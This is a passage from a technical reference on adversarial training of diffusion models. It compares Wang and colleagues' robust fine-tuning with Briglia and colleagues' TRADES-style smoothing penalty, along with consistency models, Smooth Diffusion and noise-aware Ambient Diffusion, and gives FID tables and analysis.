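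The bound could be improved by keeping the KL divergence in the formula. The proof uses Talagrand's inequality, which limits the average distance samples must move to turn a Gaussian into another distribution. This limit shrinks as the KL divergence between the two distributions shrinks, but the proof replaces the divergence with 1. If the divergence were 0.01, keeping it would guarantee a probability of at least about 65% at every noise level for η = 0.4. This figure applies to Euclidean length, as Talagrand's inequality does, although the proposition adds up absolute changes. The theory is therefore a reasonable motivation for the loss, and the case for using the loss depends on the experiments.

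### The training loop

The method uses the "free" form of adversarial training, in which one backward pass updates both the perturbation and the network. For each batch, the algorithm draws images, a step t and noise ε, and sets δ to zero. It then repeats the following K times:

1. Compute the loss ‖ε̂(xₜ + σₜδ, t) − (ε + δ)‖² and its gradients.
2. Move the perturbation σₜδ a fixed distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
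3. Update the network's weights to lower the loss.

The first pass through the loop is an ordinary denoising update, since δ is still zero. Unlike TRADES, the method needs no random start, because its loss compares the prediction with the true noise instead of with another prediction, so the gradient is generally nonzero even at δ = 0. Shafahi and colleagues' version for classifiers carried the perturbation over from one batch to the next, but here it is reset to zero for each batch.

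The perturbations are very small. With α = 0.1 and K = 5, the network never trains on one longer than 0.4. By comparison, the ordinary noise for a 32 × 32 colour image at σₜ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, and input perturbation with γ = 0.1 would add noise of length 2.8.

Direction can make up for size. For an ideal denoiser, the formula for ∂ε̂/∂xₜ in the previous section implies that the first move of δ is along

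Cov(x₀ | xₜ)(x̂₀ − x₀)

The search therefore changes the input to increase the current error in the clean-image estimate, mainly in image features that the noise has left ambiguous. Random noise, by contrast, spreads its effect over thousands of directions, most of which the denoiser already handles correctly.

In the Gaussian example, adversarial training also differs from input perturbation in that it makes the denoiser remove more noise than the ideal one, while input perturbation makes it remove less. Adversarial training has this effect because its worst-case loss contains the equivariance penalty and a second term, both of which increase the amount of noise removed. Yet both methods improved FID with IDDPM on CIFAR-10 at 10, 20 and 50 steps, so the amount of noise removed cannot fully explain the improvement.

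### Results on image quality

Wang and colleagues started from pretrained ADM models for CIFAR-10 and for 64 × 64 ImageNet images. They fine-tuned them for 150,000 and 50,000 updates respectively, and gave the same number of updates to two comparison models, one with the ordinary loss and one with input perturbation. The ordinary comparison matters because extra training alone can improve a model. These are some of the FIDs:

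| Dataset and sampler | Steps | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary | Input perturbation | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver | 5 | 27.72 | 27.82 | 32.43 | 17.36 |
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver | 10 | 7.21 | 7.22 | 8.87 | 5.78 |
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver | 50 | 4.24 | 4.15 | 9.68 | 4.34 |
| ImageNet, IDDPM | 50 | 5.30 | 5.26 | 3.83 | 4.01 |
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM | 5 | 37.99 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 |
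| CIFAR-10, IDDPM | 50 | 4.55 | 4.34 | 3.42 | 3.34 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 50 | 4.68 | 4.15 | 4.89 | 3.07 |

The full results cover four samplers on both datasets. With 5 to 20 steps, adversarial training had the best FID in 31 of 32 comparisons. With 50 to 200 steps, it had the best FID in 18 of 24. In the other six, its FID was worse by 0.03 to 0.19, and five of those were on ImageNet. The tables give one score per setting and no error bars, so differences this small may be chance, but the large gains at few steps are much less likely to be.

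Adversarial training helps most when the sampler takes few steps. Errors then have fewer steps to build up over, but each one is larger, so the sampler's inputs drift further from the training data. *Few-Step Diffusion Sampling Through Instance-Aware Discretizations* (2026) also describes this mismatch as especially damaging with few steps, and counters it with learned corrections that shift and rescale the sampler's states.

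One of the four samplers, ES, already corrects for the mismatch by scaling down the predicted noise. Adversarial training still improved its FID on CIFAR-10 at 20 steps from 5.19 to 4.36, so the two corrections do not fully overlap.

Wang and colleagues also measured how useful the images are by training a classifier only on generated CIFAR-10 images and testing it on real ones. The classifier reached 91.6% accuracy with images from the adversarially trained model, 91.0% with images from ADM and 89.2% with images from the input-perturbation model. A classifier trained on real images reached 92.5%. The input-perturbation images led to lower accuracy than ADM's even though they had a better FID with the same sampler and number of steps.

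### Speed and sensitivity to the step size

PGD with three attack steps searches more thoroughly for the worst perturbation than the free algorithm does, but this brought no clear benefit, and the free algorithm was 2.6 times as fast. After the same number of weight updates on CIFAR-10, the two had nearly equal FIDs with IDDPM and DDIM at 50 steps. The free algorithm had lower (better) FIDs with ES at 20 steps (5.98 against 6.42) and with DPM-Solver at 10 (6.05 against 7.60).

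The size of each attack step, α, matters much more. These are the FIDs on CIFAR-10 with IDDPM:

| α | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.91 | 21.94 | 10.58 | 4.34 |
| 0.05 | 51.72 | 25.48 | 10.38 | 4.36 |
| 0.1 | 37.15 | 15.88 | 6.60 | 3.34 |
| 0.5 | 63.73 | 27.57 | 7.23 | 3.42 |

At 5 steps, all three settings of α gave worse scores than ordinary fine-tuning, although α = 0.1 was close. At 10 steps, α = 0.05 and α = 0.5 were still worse. The result for α = 0.05 is particularly hard to explain. As α approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary training that uses each batch several times, so a weak perturbation should give a score close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. It does at 20 and 50 steps, but at 5 steps the score is 15 points worse. Reusing batches might be responsible, or scores at so few steps might vary a lot between training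 runs. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help distinguish between these explanations.

On ImageNet, the best of the three perturbation lengths tested was 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger images need longer perturbations because a vector's length grows with its number of dimensions. Limiting the Euclidean length worked better than limiting the largest change to any pixel or the sum of all changes.

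Adversarial training often slows learning in classifiers. For diffusion models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it was behind ordinary training for the first 100,000 updates but clearly ahead by 200,000. In fine-tuning, it improved the models faster than ordinary training from the start.

All these experiments measure the quality of generated images, even though the paper's title includes the words "adversarial robustness". Wang and colleagues did not attack the finished models, so the results give no evidence about resistance to an attacker. They also did not measure the mismatch itself. A smaller mismatch would be expected to improve FID, but so could a denoiser that is easier to sample from for some other reason.

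### Consistency models

A consistency model f(xₜ, t) turns a noisy image xₜ into a clean one in a single step. It is usually trained using an existing diffusion model, which moves a noisy image xₜ₊₁ one step along its path to a slightly less noisy x̂ₜ. Both points should lead to the same clean image, so the loss is the distance between f(x̂ₜ, t) and f(xₜ₊₁, t + 1).

The mismatch here arises during training. The diffusion model is imperfect and its step has a finite size, so x̂ₜ misses the true path by a small error. Wang and colleagues therefore trained against the worst error of limited size:

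max over δ of d( f(x̂ₜ + δ, t), f(xₜ₊₁, t + 1) ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ η

where d is a distance between images and δ is in units of the image. The target does not move with δ, because the output is a clean image and invariance is therefore the right rule. The perturbed branch uses a slowly updated copy of the network, as is usual for consistency models. The main network learns to match the copy's output at the perturbed point, and the copy then gradually takes on the main network's weights.

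They tested the method on a text-to-image model that generates 512 × 512 images, built from Stable Diffusion v1.5. The comparison model had the same settings and training data. With 30,000 captions from the MS-COCO collection, the FIDs were:

| Training | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.43 | 12.61 | 11.61 | 12.62 |
| Adversarial | 23.34 | 11.28 | 10.31 | 10.68 |

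The match between image and caption, as measured by the CLIP model, also improved slightly in every column. Errors can't accumulate over a single step, so the one-step gain has to come from better training. From four steps to eight, the ordinary model's FID worsened by 1.01 and the adversarial model's by 0.37, which fits the idea that adversarial training also limits accumulation.

### Training on the model's actual mistakes

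Several papers from 2025 and 2026 train on errors that the model actually makes, an approach that Wang and colleagues thought required too much computation. *SOAR* (2026) runs the model's own sampler to produce inputs that have drifted off course, then trains the model to correct them. It argues that real drift gives a more direct training signal than the artificial noise used in input perturbation. Shen and colleagues' ADT also runs the sampler during training, but uses a discriminator to evaluate the final image.

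Ahn and colleagues avoid running the whole sampler by adding a second network, the corrector, which learns to predict the true image from the denoiser's clean-image estimate. During sampling, the corrector revises the estimate several times before the sampler moves to the next step. They use fewer sampling steps to keep the total number of network evaluations at about 250.

On 256 × 256 ImageNet images, FID fell from 9.58 to 2.07 for DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model, and from 8.55 to 1.92 for SiT, a related model. The extra training was short, and for one of the models it used only 1.25% as many updates as pretraining.

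These gains are much larger than those Wang and colleagues found with 50 or more steps, but reducing the mismatch may account for only part of them. For DiT, the share of generated images that resemble real ones (precision) rose from 0.668 to 0.811, while the share of real variety that the model covers (recall) fell from 0.676 to 0.603. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the influence of the class label, produces almost the same pattern, with a precision of 0.818, a recall of 0.581 and an FID of 2.51. The corrector may therefore also be favouring typical images. Ahn and colleagues found that repeated correction can improve samples while making the estimates less accurate on training inputs. They hypothesize that correction works by reducing the mismatch.

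Researchers also disagree about what the mismatch consists of. *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) argues that its underlying cause is a wrong proportion of signal to noise. In training, each step number comes with the same proportion, but a partly generated image can contain more or less noise than its step number implies. If so, a sampler might fix much of the problem by adjusting that proportion, without searching for worst-case perturbations. An earlier method already chooses a step number that better matches the image's noise level during sampling. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 at 50 steps, that method had an FID of 3.52, compared with 3.07 for adversarial training.

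Work on text offers a way to measure the mismatch directly. Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in hidden words over several rounds. *MemDLM* (2026) divides a model's loss on its own partly generated text by its loss on real text with the same share of words hidden. For a standard model, this ratio rose steeply as generation went on. The ratio may overstate the mismatch, because a model that has begun a different but equally good answer will also predict the reference answer badly. Even so, a similar ratio for images would test Wang and colleagues' explanation better than FID can.

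Some gaps between training and use don't involve a model's own errors. *Adaptive Block Diffusion* (Jain, 2026) shows that language models trained to fill in blocks of one length do badly on other lengths, and that training on many lengths fixes this. The same principle applies in Wang and colleagues' theory, where the guarantee covers only conditions that training included.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial training in its original form, on a classifier. The method starts from real images and runs a pretrained generator backwards. Even an imperfect generator returns to a real image if it runs forwards from any point on such a path. The classifier learns to distinguish points on these backward paths from points the generator reaches in normal use, and its gradient pushes new samples toward the backward paths. Adversarial training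 keeps that gradient stable enough to follow. The corrections lowered FID on CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet with fewer sampling steps and without retraining the generator.

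## How does adversarial training work as a smoothing penalty?

Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary training loss with its worst case near each noisy image. Briglia and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty that compares the denoiser's outputs on two neighbouring inputs:

‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε‖² + λₜ · ‖ε̂(xₜ + σₜδ, t) − [ε̂(xₜ, t) + δ]‖²

The term before the plus sign is DDPM's usual denoising loss. The penalty is zero when the predicted noise changes by exactly δ, which is the equivariance condition. The weight λₜ depends on the noise level.

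"Smoothing" best describes the penalty's effect on the clean-image estimate. As shown earlier, penalizing departures from equivariance amounts to penalizing changes in that estimate when the noisy image changes slightly. Reducing the penalty therefore makes the estimate vary more gradually between neighbouring noisy images. Sampling paths that start close together should then end at similar images, and an error in one step should matter less. The penalty encourages similar estimates at nearby points with the same noise level, whereas a consistency model ties together outputs at different noise levels along one path.

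The penalty only works alongside the denoising term. On its own, a model that always estimated the same clean image would satisfy it perfectly.

### The debt to TRADES

Briglia and colleagues modelled the loss on TRADES. Like the closeness term in TRADES, the penalty compares two of the network's outputs without using the correct answer, which here is the true noise ε. The main change is the added δ, which makes the penalty encourage equivariance instead of invariance.

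Wang and colleagues use a simpler loss, in which the target is the true noise plus δ. Briglia and colleagues argued that this loss enforces equivariance but not smoothness, because the network's two outputs never interact.

In the earlier example with data at +1 and −1, the true noise was 0.5 and the denoiser predicted 0.52, an error of +0.02. With δ = 0.5, the true noise becomes 1.0. Predictions of 1.02 and 0.98 would then have the same true-noise loss, since each is off by 0.02. The penalty is zero for 1.02, which is 0.5 above the original prediction, but positive for 0.98, where the error changes from +0.02 to −0.02. The penalty therefore depends on whether the error changes between neighbouring inputs, while the denoising term penalises the size of the error.

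### One training iteration

For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw an image x₀, noise ε and a step t, and form the noisy image xₜ.
2. Draw a random start for δ, with each value uniform between −r(t) and r(t), where r(t) is the permitted radius at that step.
3. Compute how much this perturbation changes the prediction, J = ‖ε̂(xₜ + σₜδ, t) − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖², and the gradient of J with respect to the perturbation.
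4. Take one FGSM step, moving each value of δ by r(t)/√3 in the direction that raises J.
5. Project δ back within the bound by clipping any value that lies beyond ±r(t).
6. Compute the full loss with this δ and update the network's weights.

For example, if r(t) is 0.65, the FGSM step is about 0.38. An upward step moves a starting value of −0.2 to 0.18. It would move a starting value of 0.5 to 0.88, so the projection returns it to 0.65.

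As in TRADES, the search needs a random start because the gradient is zero at δ = 0. The start is centred on zero because a perturbation with a nonzero average would bias the noise estimate. Briglia and colleagues also trained models with random perturbations alone, skipping steps 3 to 5. They compare that version to randomized smoothing.

### Two ways of writing the perturbation

The loss in the paper adds δ to both xₜ and the predicted noise. These changes do not match, because adding δ to the image changes its noise by δ/σₜ. At σₜ = 0.1, the correct change in the prediction would be ten times the δ used in the loss. Implementing the loss as written would therefore train the denoiser to respond far too weakly to δ, which is close to training it to be invariant.

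The paper's algorithm resolves the conflict by forming the perturbed input as √ᾱₜ x₀ + σₜ(ε + δ), so the image changes by σₜδ and the noise by δ, as in the notation used here. "xₜ + δ" is only a label for that input. Wang and colleagues instead measure the perturbation in image units and divide it by σₜ before adding it to the target. Both conventions describe the same equivariance condition.

### How large is the perturbation?

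The radius depends on the noise level:

r(t) = (σₜ^ω + c·u) / σₜ

Briglia and colleagues set the exponent ω to 2 and the floor c to 8/255, or about 0.031. The multiplier u is a random number between 0.5 and 2 that varies the floor during training.

The image changes by σₜδ, so the division by σₜ cancels, and no number in the image can change by more than σₜ² + c·u. With σₜ = 0.6 and u = 1, the limit is 0.36 + 0.031 = 0.391, so r(t) is 0.391/0.6, or 0.65. With σₜ = 0.1, the limit is 0.01 + 0.031 = 0.041, and r(t) is 0.41.

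Briglia and colleagues explained the limit's shape in the first version of their paper. The perturbation can be large near pure noise, but later, when the model is forming the image's content, a large one could move xₜ from one kind of image to another. The penalty would then pull two different clean-image estimates together and blur the distinction between them. A higher exponent helps prevent this by shrinking the perturbation sooner. At σₜ = 0.6, exponents of 1, 2 and 4 give limits of 0.6, 0.36 and 0.13 before the floor is added. The floor keeps the penalty active near the end of sampling. They found that without it, the model may smooth too little and leave noise in the data.

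The perturbation shrinks steadily in image units. In units of the noise, however, r(t) falls to a minimum of about 0.35 at σₜ = 0.18 and then rises, because the floor stays fixed while the noise shrinks. At σₜ = 0.02 it is 1.59, so the perturbation can be larger than the noise in the image. For the last steps, the denoiser therefore learns to remove disturbances that ordinary training would not include at that noise level. This suits a method meant to clean up corrupted data, but the denoiser may also remove real fine detail.

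### How strong is the penalty?

The weight also varies with the noise level:

λₜ = √3 · λ / (u · r(t)), with λ = 0.3

A value drawn uniformly between −r(t) and r(t) has a standard deviation of r(t)/√3, so the formula reduces the weight when the perturbation is large. It does so only partly, because the penalty grows with the square of δ. Multiplying the weight by the average of δ² gives a strength that still rises in proportion to r(t). With u = 1 and random perturbations, the values are:

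| Noise level σₜ | Limit on the change in the image | Radius r(t) | Weight λₜ | Weight × average δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 0.032 | 1.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The last column is the quantity k from the one-dimensional Gaussian example, in which the equivariance penalty divided the standard deviation of the generated data by √(1 + k). In that example, values of k from 0.07 to 0.28 would reduce the standard deviation by 3% to 11%. This estimate is rough because photographs are not Gaussian and k changes during sampling, but it suggests that these settings reduce variety modestly when the perturbations are random.

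Briglia and colleagues report that raising λ to 0.5 smoothed images too much on several datasets, while low values removed too little noise. The useful range is therefore fairly narrow, and the best value probably depends on how noisy the training data are.

### What the search looks for

In Wang and colleagues' method, the search for δ raises the same loss that training then lowers, as in TRADES with its closeness term. In Briglia and colleagues' method, however, the search raises J, the change in the prediction, while training lowers the departure from equivariance. The perturbation that changes the prediction most is not necessarily the one that violates equivariance most.

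For an ideal denoiser, a perturbation that makes J large can make the penalty small, and vice versa. In the earlier example, a patch of 100 pixels shares one unknown brightness. If a perturbation brightens the whole patch evenly, the noise prediction moves by only about 1% of δ, so J is almost zero while the penalty is close to its weight times the squared size of δ. If the perturbation instead raises some pixels and lowers others so that the changes cancel, the prediction moves by all of δ. J is then large and the penalty is zero, so a search on J favours this second pattern.

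The search may also do little more than lengthen the perturbation. Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so a good denoiser treats most of a random perturbation as noise, and its prediction changes by roughly δ. The easiest way to raise J is then to push every value of δ away from zero. With a step of r(t)/√3 and clipping, this would increase the root mean square of those values from 0.58 to 0.92 times the radius, making the squared penalty about 2.5 times as large. If adversarial perturbations outperform random ones, their greater length could be part of the reason.

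A trained denoiser is not ideal, however, and in some places its prediction may change by much more than δ. Both J and the penalty are large there, so the search does find that kind of instability. Searching on the penalty itself would also find places where the prediction changes too little, but Briglia and colleagues do not report trying this.

### The variational argument

Briglia and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the two-part loss in their paper's appendix. DDPM's loss comes from a variational bound, an upper limit on the negative log-likelihood of the data. This bound splits into KL divergences, most of which compare one true denoising step with the model's version of it. Briglia and colleagues treat the perturbation as an extra step in the noising process, from xₜ to the perturbed input, and repeat the derivation. The new bound contains a KL divergence for undoing the ordinary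 noise, which is reduced by predicting ε, and another for undoing the perturbation, which is reduced by predicting δ.

This makes a two-part loss plausible but does not produce the penalty. DDPM can replace its KL divergences with squared errors because the distributions are Gaussian with fixed variances. The appendix assumes that the perturbation step is Gaussian too, but that step is a uniform draw followed by a sign step and clipping, which is not Gaussian. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that they have no model of this step's distribution, because it depends on the attack and the network's current weights.

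The derivation also does not determine the weight λₜ or explain why the target should be the network's own prediction. A loss that uses the true noise as its target would fit the argument equally well. Choosing between the two losses therefore requires experiments, and neither paper compares them on the same task.

### How the two objectives differ

The two methods for diffusion models parallel two methods for classifiers. Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers on the perturbed input with the correct label, and Wang and colleagues show that their own loss has the same general form. For a known image x₀, the correct noise prediction at any input x is (x − √ᾱₜ x₀)/σₜ, so the target changes with the input. Briglia and colleagues' loss corresponds to TRADES, the other classifier method.

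| | Briglia and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising loss | Kept, with a penalty added | Replaced by the loss at the perturbed input |
| Target at the perturbed input | The network's own prediction at xₜ, plus δ | The true noise, plus δ |
| What the search raises | The change in the prediction | The training loss |
| Search | One sign step from a random start | Three or five passes, starting from zero |
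| Bound | On each value separately | On overall length |
| Main experiments | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning |

Briglia and colleagues use much larger perturbations than Wang and colleagues. For a 32 × 32 colour image at σₜ = 0.5, the random start in Briglia and colleagues' method adds a perturbation of length 9, and the adversarial version can reach almost 16. Wang and colleagues' best settings on CIFAR-10 allow at most 0.4. Perturbations that small may be enough to imitate a sampler's errors, but removing noise from the training data requires larger ones.

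A little algebra shows how the losses are related. Let e be the denoiser's error at the original input and e′ its error at the perturbed input, both measured against the true noise. Wang and colleagues minimise ‖e′‖², while Briglia and colleagues penalise ‖e′ − e‖². Expanding the square gives

‖e′‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖e′ − e‖² + 2e·(e′ − e)

So the true-noise loss consists of the ordinary loss, the smoothing penalty and a cross term. The cross term is positive when the perturbation makes an existing error worse. If δ is random, the cross term tends to average out, because the perturbation is about as likely to offset the error as to add to it. In the Gaussian example it vanishes exactly, and the true-noise target leads to the same kind of denoiser as the penalty. The claim that this target does not enforce smoothness is therefore too strong, at least for random perturbations.

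The cross term matters most when the search is adversarial and δ is small. Halving δ cuts the penalty to roughly a quarter but the cross term only to a half. Wang and colleagues use such small perturbations that the cross term probably dominates, so their method mainly trains against changes that worsen the denoiser's current mistakes. Briglia and colleagues' penalty has no cross term and uses much larger perturbations, so it acts more purely as smoothing.

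Either loss can be used from the start of training or only at the end. Briglia and colleagues tested the late option on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 90% of the images. Ordinary training in this set-up gave an FID of 65.4. Applying the penalty only in the last 100 epochs (passes through the dataset) lowered the FID to 23.3, and applying it throughout lowered it to 14.54. Late use therefore achieved most of the improvement, but its FID was almost nine points worse than with full use. Briglia and colleagues describe the two results as similar.

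### Who was first?

Wang and colleagues say they were the first to study the mismatch between training and sampling through distributionally robust optimisation. Briglia and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to bring adversarial training into diffusion model training, and the first to connect it with denoising. In the first version of their paper, they called their work the first principled approach.

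The broad claim does not hold, because Wang and colleagues had already published adversarial training for diffusion models. The 2026 version cites their paper and describes its loss as a similar equivariant loss. Briglia and colleagues correctly add that the earlier work did not demonstrate resistance to attacks or to noisy data. Briglia and colleagues' new contributions are the TRADES-style penalty and the tests of both kinds of resistance. They also credit Nguyen and Raff with an earlier adversarial loss for regression (predicting numbers) on tabular data.

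### The contrast with Smooth Diffusion

An older method also controls how the clean-image estimate responds to the noise, but aims for a constant response instead of a small one. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Diffusion*, started from a problem with Stable Diffusion. When they moved gradually from one starting noise to another, the generated image sometimes changed abruptly, and realistic photographs of dogs turned into cartoons partway through. They wanted equal changes in the noise to produce equal changes in the image. Their penalty is

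(σₜ · ‖Jᵀv‖ − a)²

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the clean-image estimate with respect to ε (not the search objective above), and v is a random vector of length 1 in image space. The constant a is a running average of σₜ‖Jᵀv‖ during training. The method needs no search for a worst case, because v is random and backpropagation gives Jᵀv directly. Guo and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion v1.5 for 30,000 updates with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network.

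Smooth Diffusion's penalty pulls responses toward their average from both sides. If the average a is 2, responses of 1 and 3 incur the same penalty. Briglia and colleagues therefore describe the method inaccurately when they say it aims to reduce the size of the gradient. Their own penalty reaches zero only when the clean-image estimate does not respond at all. The penalties differ because Smooth Diffusion is meant for editing, where an image should respond predictably, while Briglia and colleagues train on corrupted data, where the model should ignore part of its input.

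The penalties used by Briglia and colleagues and by Smooth Diffusion both act on the clean-image estimate at a single noise level. The two methods are therefore more alike than Briglia and colleagues suggest when they say that they smooth sampling trajectories, while Smooth Diffusion smooths embeddings, the model's internal representations of images.

Smooth Diffusion's penalty would conflict with accurate denoising if it were enforced strictly, as strict equivariance does. Guo and colleagues note that the penalty is smallest when J stretches all directions equally. But for an ideal denoiser, J is proportional to the covariance of the clean images compatible with xₜ, which is much larger in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others. They tested their method on image generation, interpolation, reconstruction and editing, but not on attacks or corrupted training data, so it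 remains an open question whether a constant response would also make a model robust.

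## Can an adversarially trained diffusion model learn clean images from noisy data?

A diffusion model learns to imitate its training images, so one trained on grainy photographs generates grainy photographs. Briglia and colleagues tested whether their smoothing penalty could prevent this. They added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training images and left the rest clean. The training algorithm had no information about which images were noisy or how strong the noise was. They measured FID against clean images, so a model that reproduced the noise would score badly.

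The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the stronger noise is equivalent to 40% of the images' natural variation. These are the FIDs with two samplers, where LSUN Bedroom is a set of 256 × 256 photographs:

| Dataset | Noise | DDPM, ordinary | DDPM, adversarial | DDIM, ordinary | DDIM, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
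| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 | 59.28 | 25.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 | 105.43 | 24.93 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 54.90 | 14.54 | 41.29 | 17.98 |
| CelebA | 0.2 | 96.03 | 16.53 | 89.28 | 20.24 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 0.1 | 53.81 | 44.07 | 50.53 | 48.90 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 0.2 | 95.85 | 44.27 | 82.20 | 61.98 |

On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, adversarial training lowered FID from 97.6 to 83.8 at noise 0.1 and from 129.4 to 80.3 at noise 0.2. Briglia and colleagues call these early results.

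Adversarial training improved FID in every case. The gains were large on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but less than two points for bedrooms at the lower noise level with DDIM. On ImageNet, FID was still above 80, which is poor.

Doubling the noise hardly changed the adversarially trained model's score on CIFAR-10, and the same method scored 28.68 even when all the training images were clean. Most of the model's remaining error therefore probably comes from the smoothing caused by the penalty.

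The Inception Score results are more mixed. The score is higher when a classifier can confidently sort the generated images into many categories. With adversarial training, it rose from 4.19 to 7.07 on CIFAR-10 at noise 0.2, but fell from 4.08 to 2.50 on bedrooms. The fall matters less because bedroom images all belong to one category.

The algorithm needs no information about the noise, but someone still has to choose the penalty's weight λ. Briglia and colleagues used 0.3 for all the datasets and both noise levels, so λ does not seem to need tuning for each case. Choosing that value would be harder without clean images to compare against.

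### Random or adversarial perturbations?

Random perturbations make training cheaper because they need no search. On CIFAR-10, however, they worked much less well:

| Perturbation during training | FID at noise 0.1 | FID at noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DDPM) | 58.05 | 102.68 |
| Random | 79.21 | 68.04 |
| Adversarial | 24.70 | 24.81 |

Briglia and colleagues write that even random perturbations bring FID far below the baselines. That is true at noise 0.2, but at 0.1 the random version's FID is 21 points worse than the unmodified model's, and its Inception Score is also worse, at 5.21 against 6.93. Strangely, the random version scored better when the data contained more noise. The table gives only one score per setting, so chance may have affected these results.

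A linear Gaussian model, which is original to this reference and extends the earlier one-dimensional example to many directions, suggests one reason why the two kinds of perturbation differ. Photographs vary a lot in a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness, and very little in most fine patterns. Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction, so it dominates where photographs vary little.

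In the one-dimensional example, the equivariance penalty divided the standard deviation of the generated data by √(1 + k), where k is the penalty's weight times the average of δ². Random perturbations have the same average size in every direction, so k is the same in every direction too, and the penalty shrinks the image content and the noise by the same factor. The generated images become less varied, but the noise stays just as strong relative to the content.

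An adversarial δ aims to change the noise prediction as much as possible. If the training data have variance v in some direction, an ideal denoiser assigns this share of any change in that direction to noise:

σₜ² / (ᾱₜv + σₜ²)

The share is close to 1 where v is small and close to 0 where v is large. If the only limit on δ were its overall length, the best choice would be to put all of δ in the direction with the lowest variance, and the penalty would then act where noise dominates.

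The search that Briglia and colleagues use is less selective because it takes a single sign step from a random start. If the share is about 1 in most directions and about 0 in a few, this search makes the penalty about 2.5 times as strong in the low-variance directions as random perturbations would, and 1.2 times as strong in the others. If k is 0.2 with random perturbations, random perturbations reduce both the noise and the broad patterns by 9%, while adversarial ones reduce the noise by 18% and the broad patterns by 10%.

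This effect goes in the right direction but is far too small to explain a drop in FID from 79.21 to 24.70. Trained denoisers are not linear, and a Gaussian cannot represent a dataset in which a tenth of the images are clean and the rest are noisy. The calculation also doesn't explain why random perturbations helped at noise 0.2.

This explanation does fit the experiment with noisy butterfly images. Both the random and the adversarial versions had much lower reconstruction error than the ordinary model, and the adversarial version seemed better at removing noise. Reconstruction error measures only what lies outside the 25 directions in which the clean images vary, so shrinking everything equally lowers it, even though this also reduces variety and can worsen FID.

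### Methods that know about the noise

Another approach is to give the training algorithm information about the noise. The best-known methods of this kind belong to the Ambient Diffusion family. The original method took images with missing pixels, hid more of their pixels, and trained a network to predict each image as it was before the extra pixels were hidden.

Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How much is a noisy image worth?*, used a version for Gaussian noise. It has to know which images are noisy and how strong their noise is. Suppose a training image y already contains noise with standard deviation ν, and the algorithm adds more until the total is νₜ. (Both are measured relative to an image at full strength, without the factor √ᾱₜ.) Nobody has the clean image, so the network cannot use it as a target. It can use y, however, because the best predictions of y and of the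 clean image are related:

prediction of y = input + (1 − ν²/νₜ²) · (prediction of clean image − input)

For example, if ν is 0.1 and νₜ is 0.2, the prediction of y lies 75% of the way from the input to the clean image that the network predicts. The loss compares this prediction of y with y itself. This works because the old and new noise are both Gaussian, so each accounts for its share of the total variance. If the algorithm had the wrong value of ν, the network would learn to remove too much noise or too little.

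The noisy images can only teach the denoiser about noise levels above ν. For lower levels, the algorithm relies on the clean images. Daras and colleagues argue that a small number is enough because noise destroys fine detail first. Noisy images still show the layout of a scene, and the clean ones supply the texture, where FID penalizes errors less. These are their FIDs on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
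|---|---|---|
| 100% clean | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 10% clean, no others | 17.30 | 17.30 |
| 10% clean and 90% noisy | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| 100% noisy | 7.55 | 12.12 |

In the last row, the sampler stops when it reaches the noise level of the training data and outputs its clean-image estimate. A more compute-intensive training method lowered the score at noise 0.1 to 3.63 but made little difference at 0.2.

The noise-aware method does far better than adversarial training when it has the information it needs. With the same mixture of clean and noisy images, adversarial training scored 24.70 and 24.81 (lower is better). On 64 × 64 ImageNet, the noise-aware method scored 1.57 and 1.68, compared with 83.8 and 80.3 for adversarial training.

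Part of the gap comes from the underlying models. When trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the model that Daras and colleagues used scored 1.99, and the ordinary DDPM that Briglia's group used scored 7.2. But the noise worsened the noise-aware method's score by less than one point, and even discarding every noisy image gave a better score than adversarial training. Anyone who can tell which images are noisy therefore has better options than adversarial training.

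The noise-aware method also works with very few clean images. At noise 0.2, with 1% of the images clean, its FID was 3.53. Daras and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 1.75 noisy images at this level are as useful as one clean image, if at least 10% of the dataset is clean.

### Taking the information away

Briglia and colleagues argue that such information is rarely available, and they tested the noise-aware method without it. In one version, the algorithm knew the strength of the noise but had unreliable labels for which images were noisy. In the other, it had no labels and treated all images alike. The FIDs on CIFAR-10 were:

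| Method | Clean data | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware, unreliable labels | 14.0 | 94.5 | 109.7 |
| Noise-aware, no labels | 14.9 | 102.7 | 105.3 |
| Adversarial training | 28.7 | 24.7 | 24.8 |

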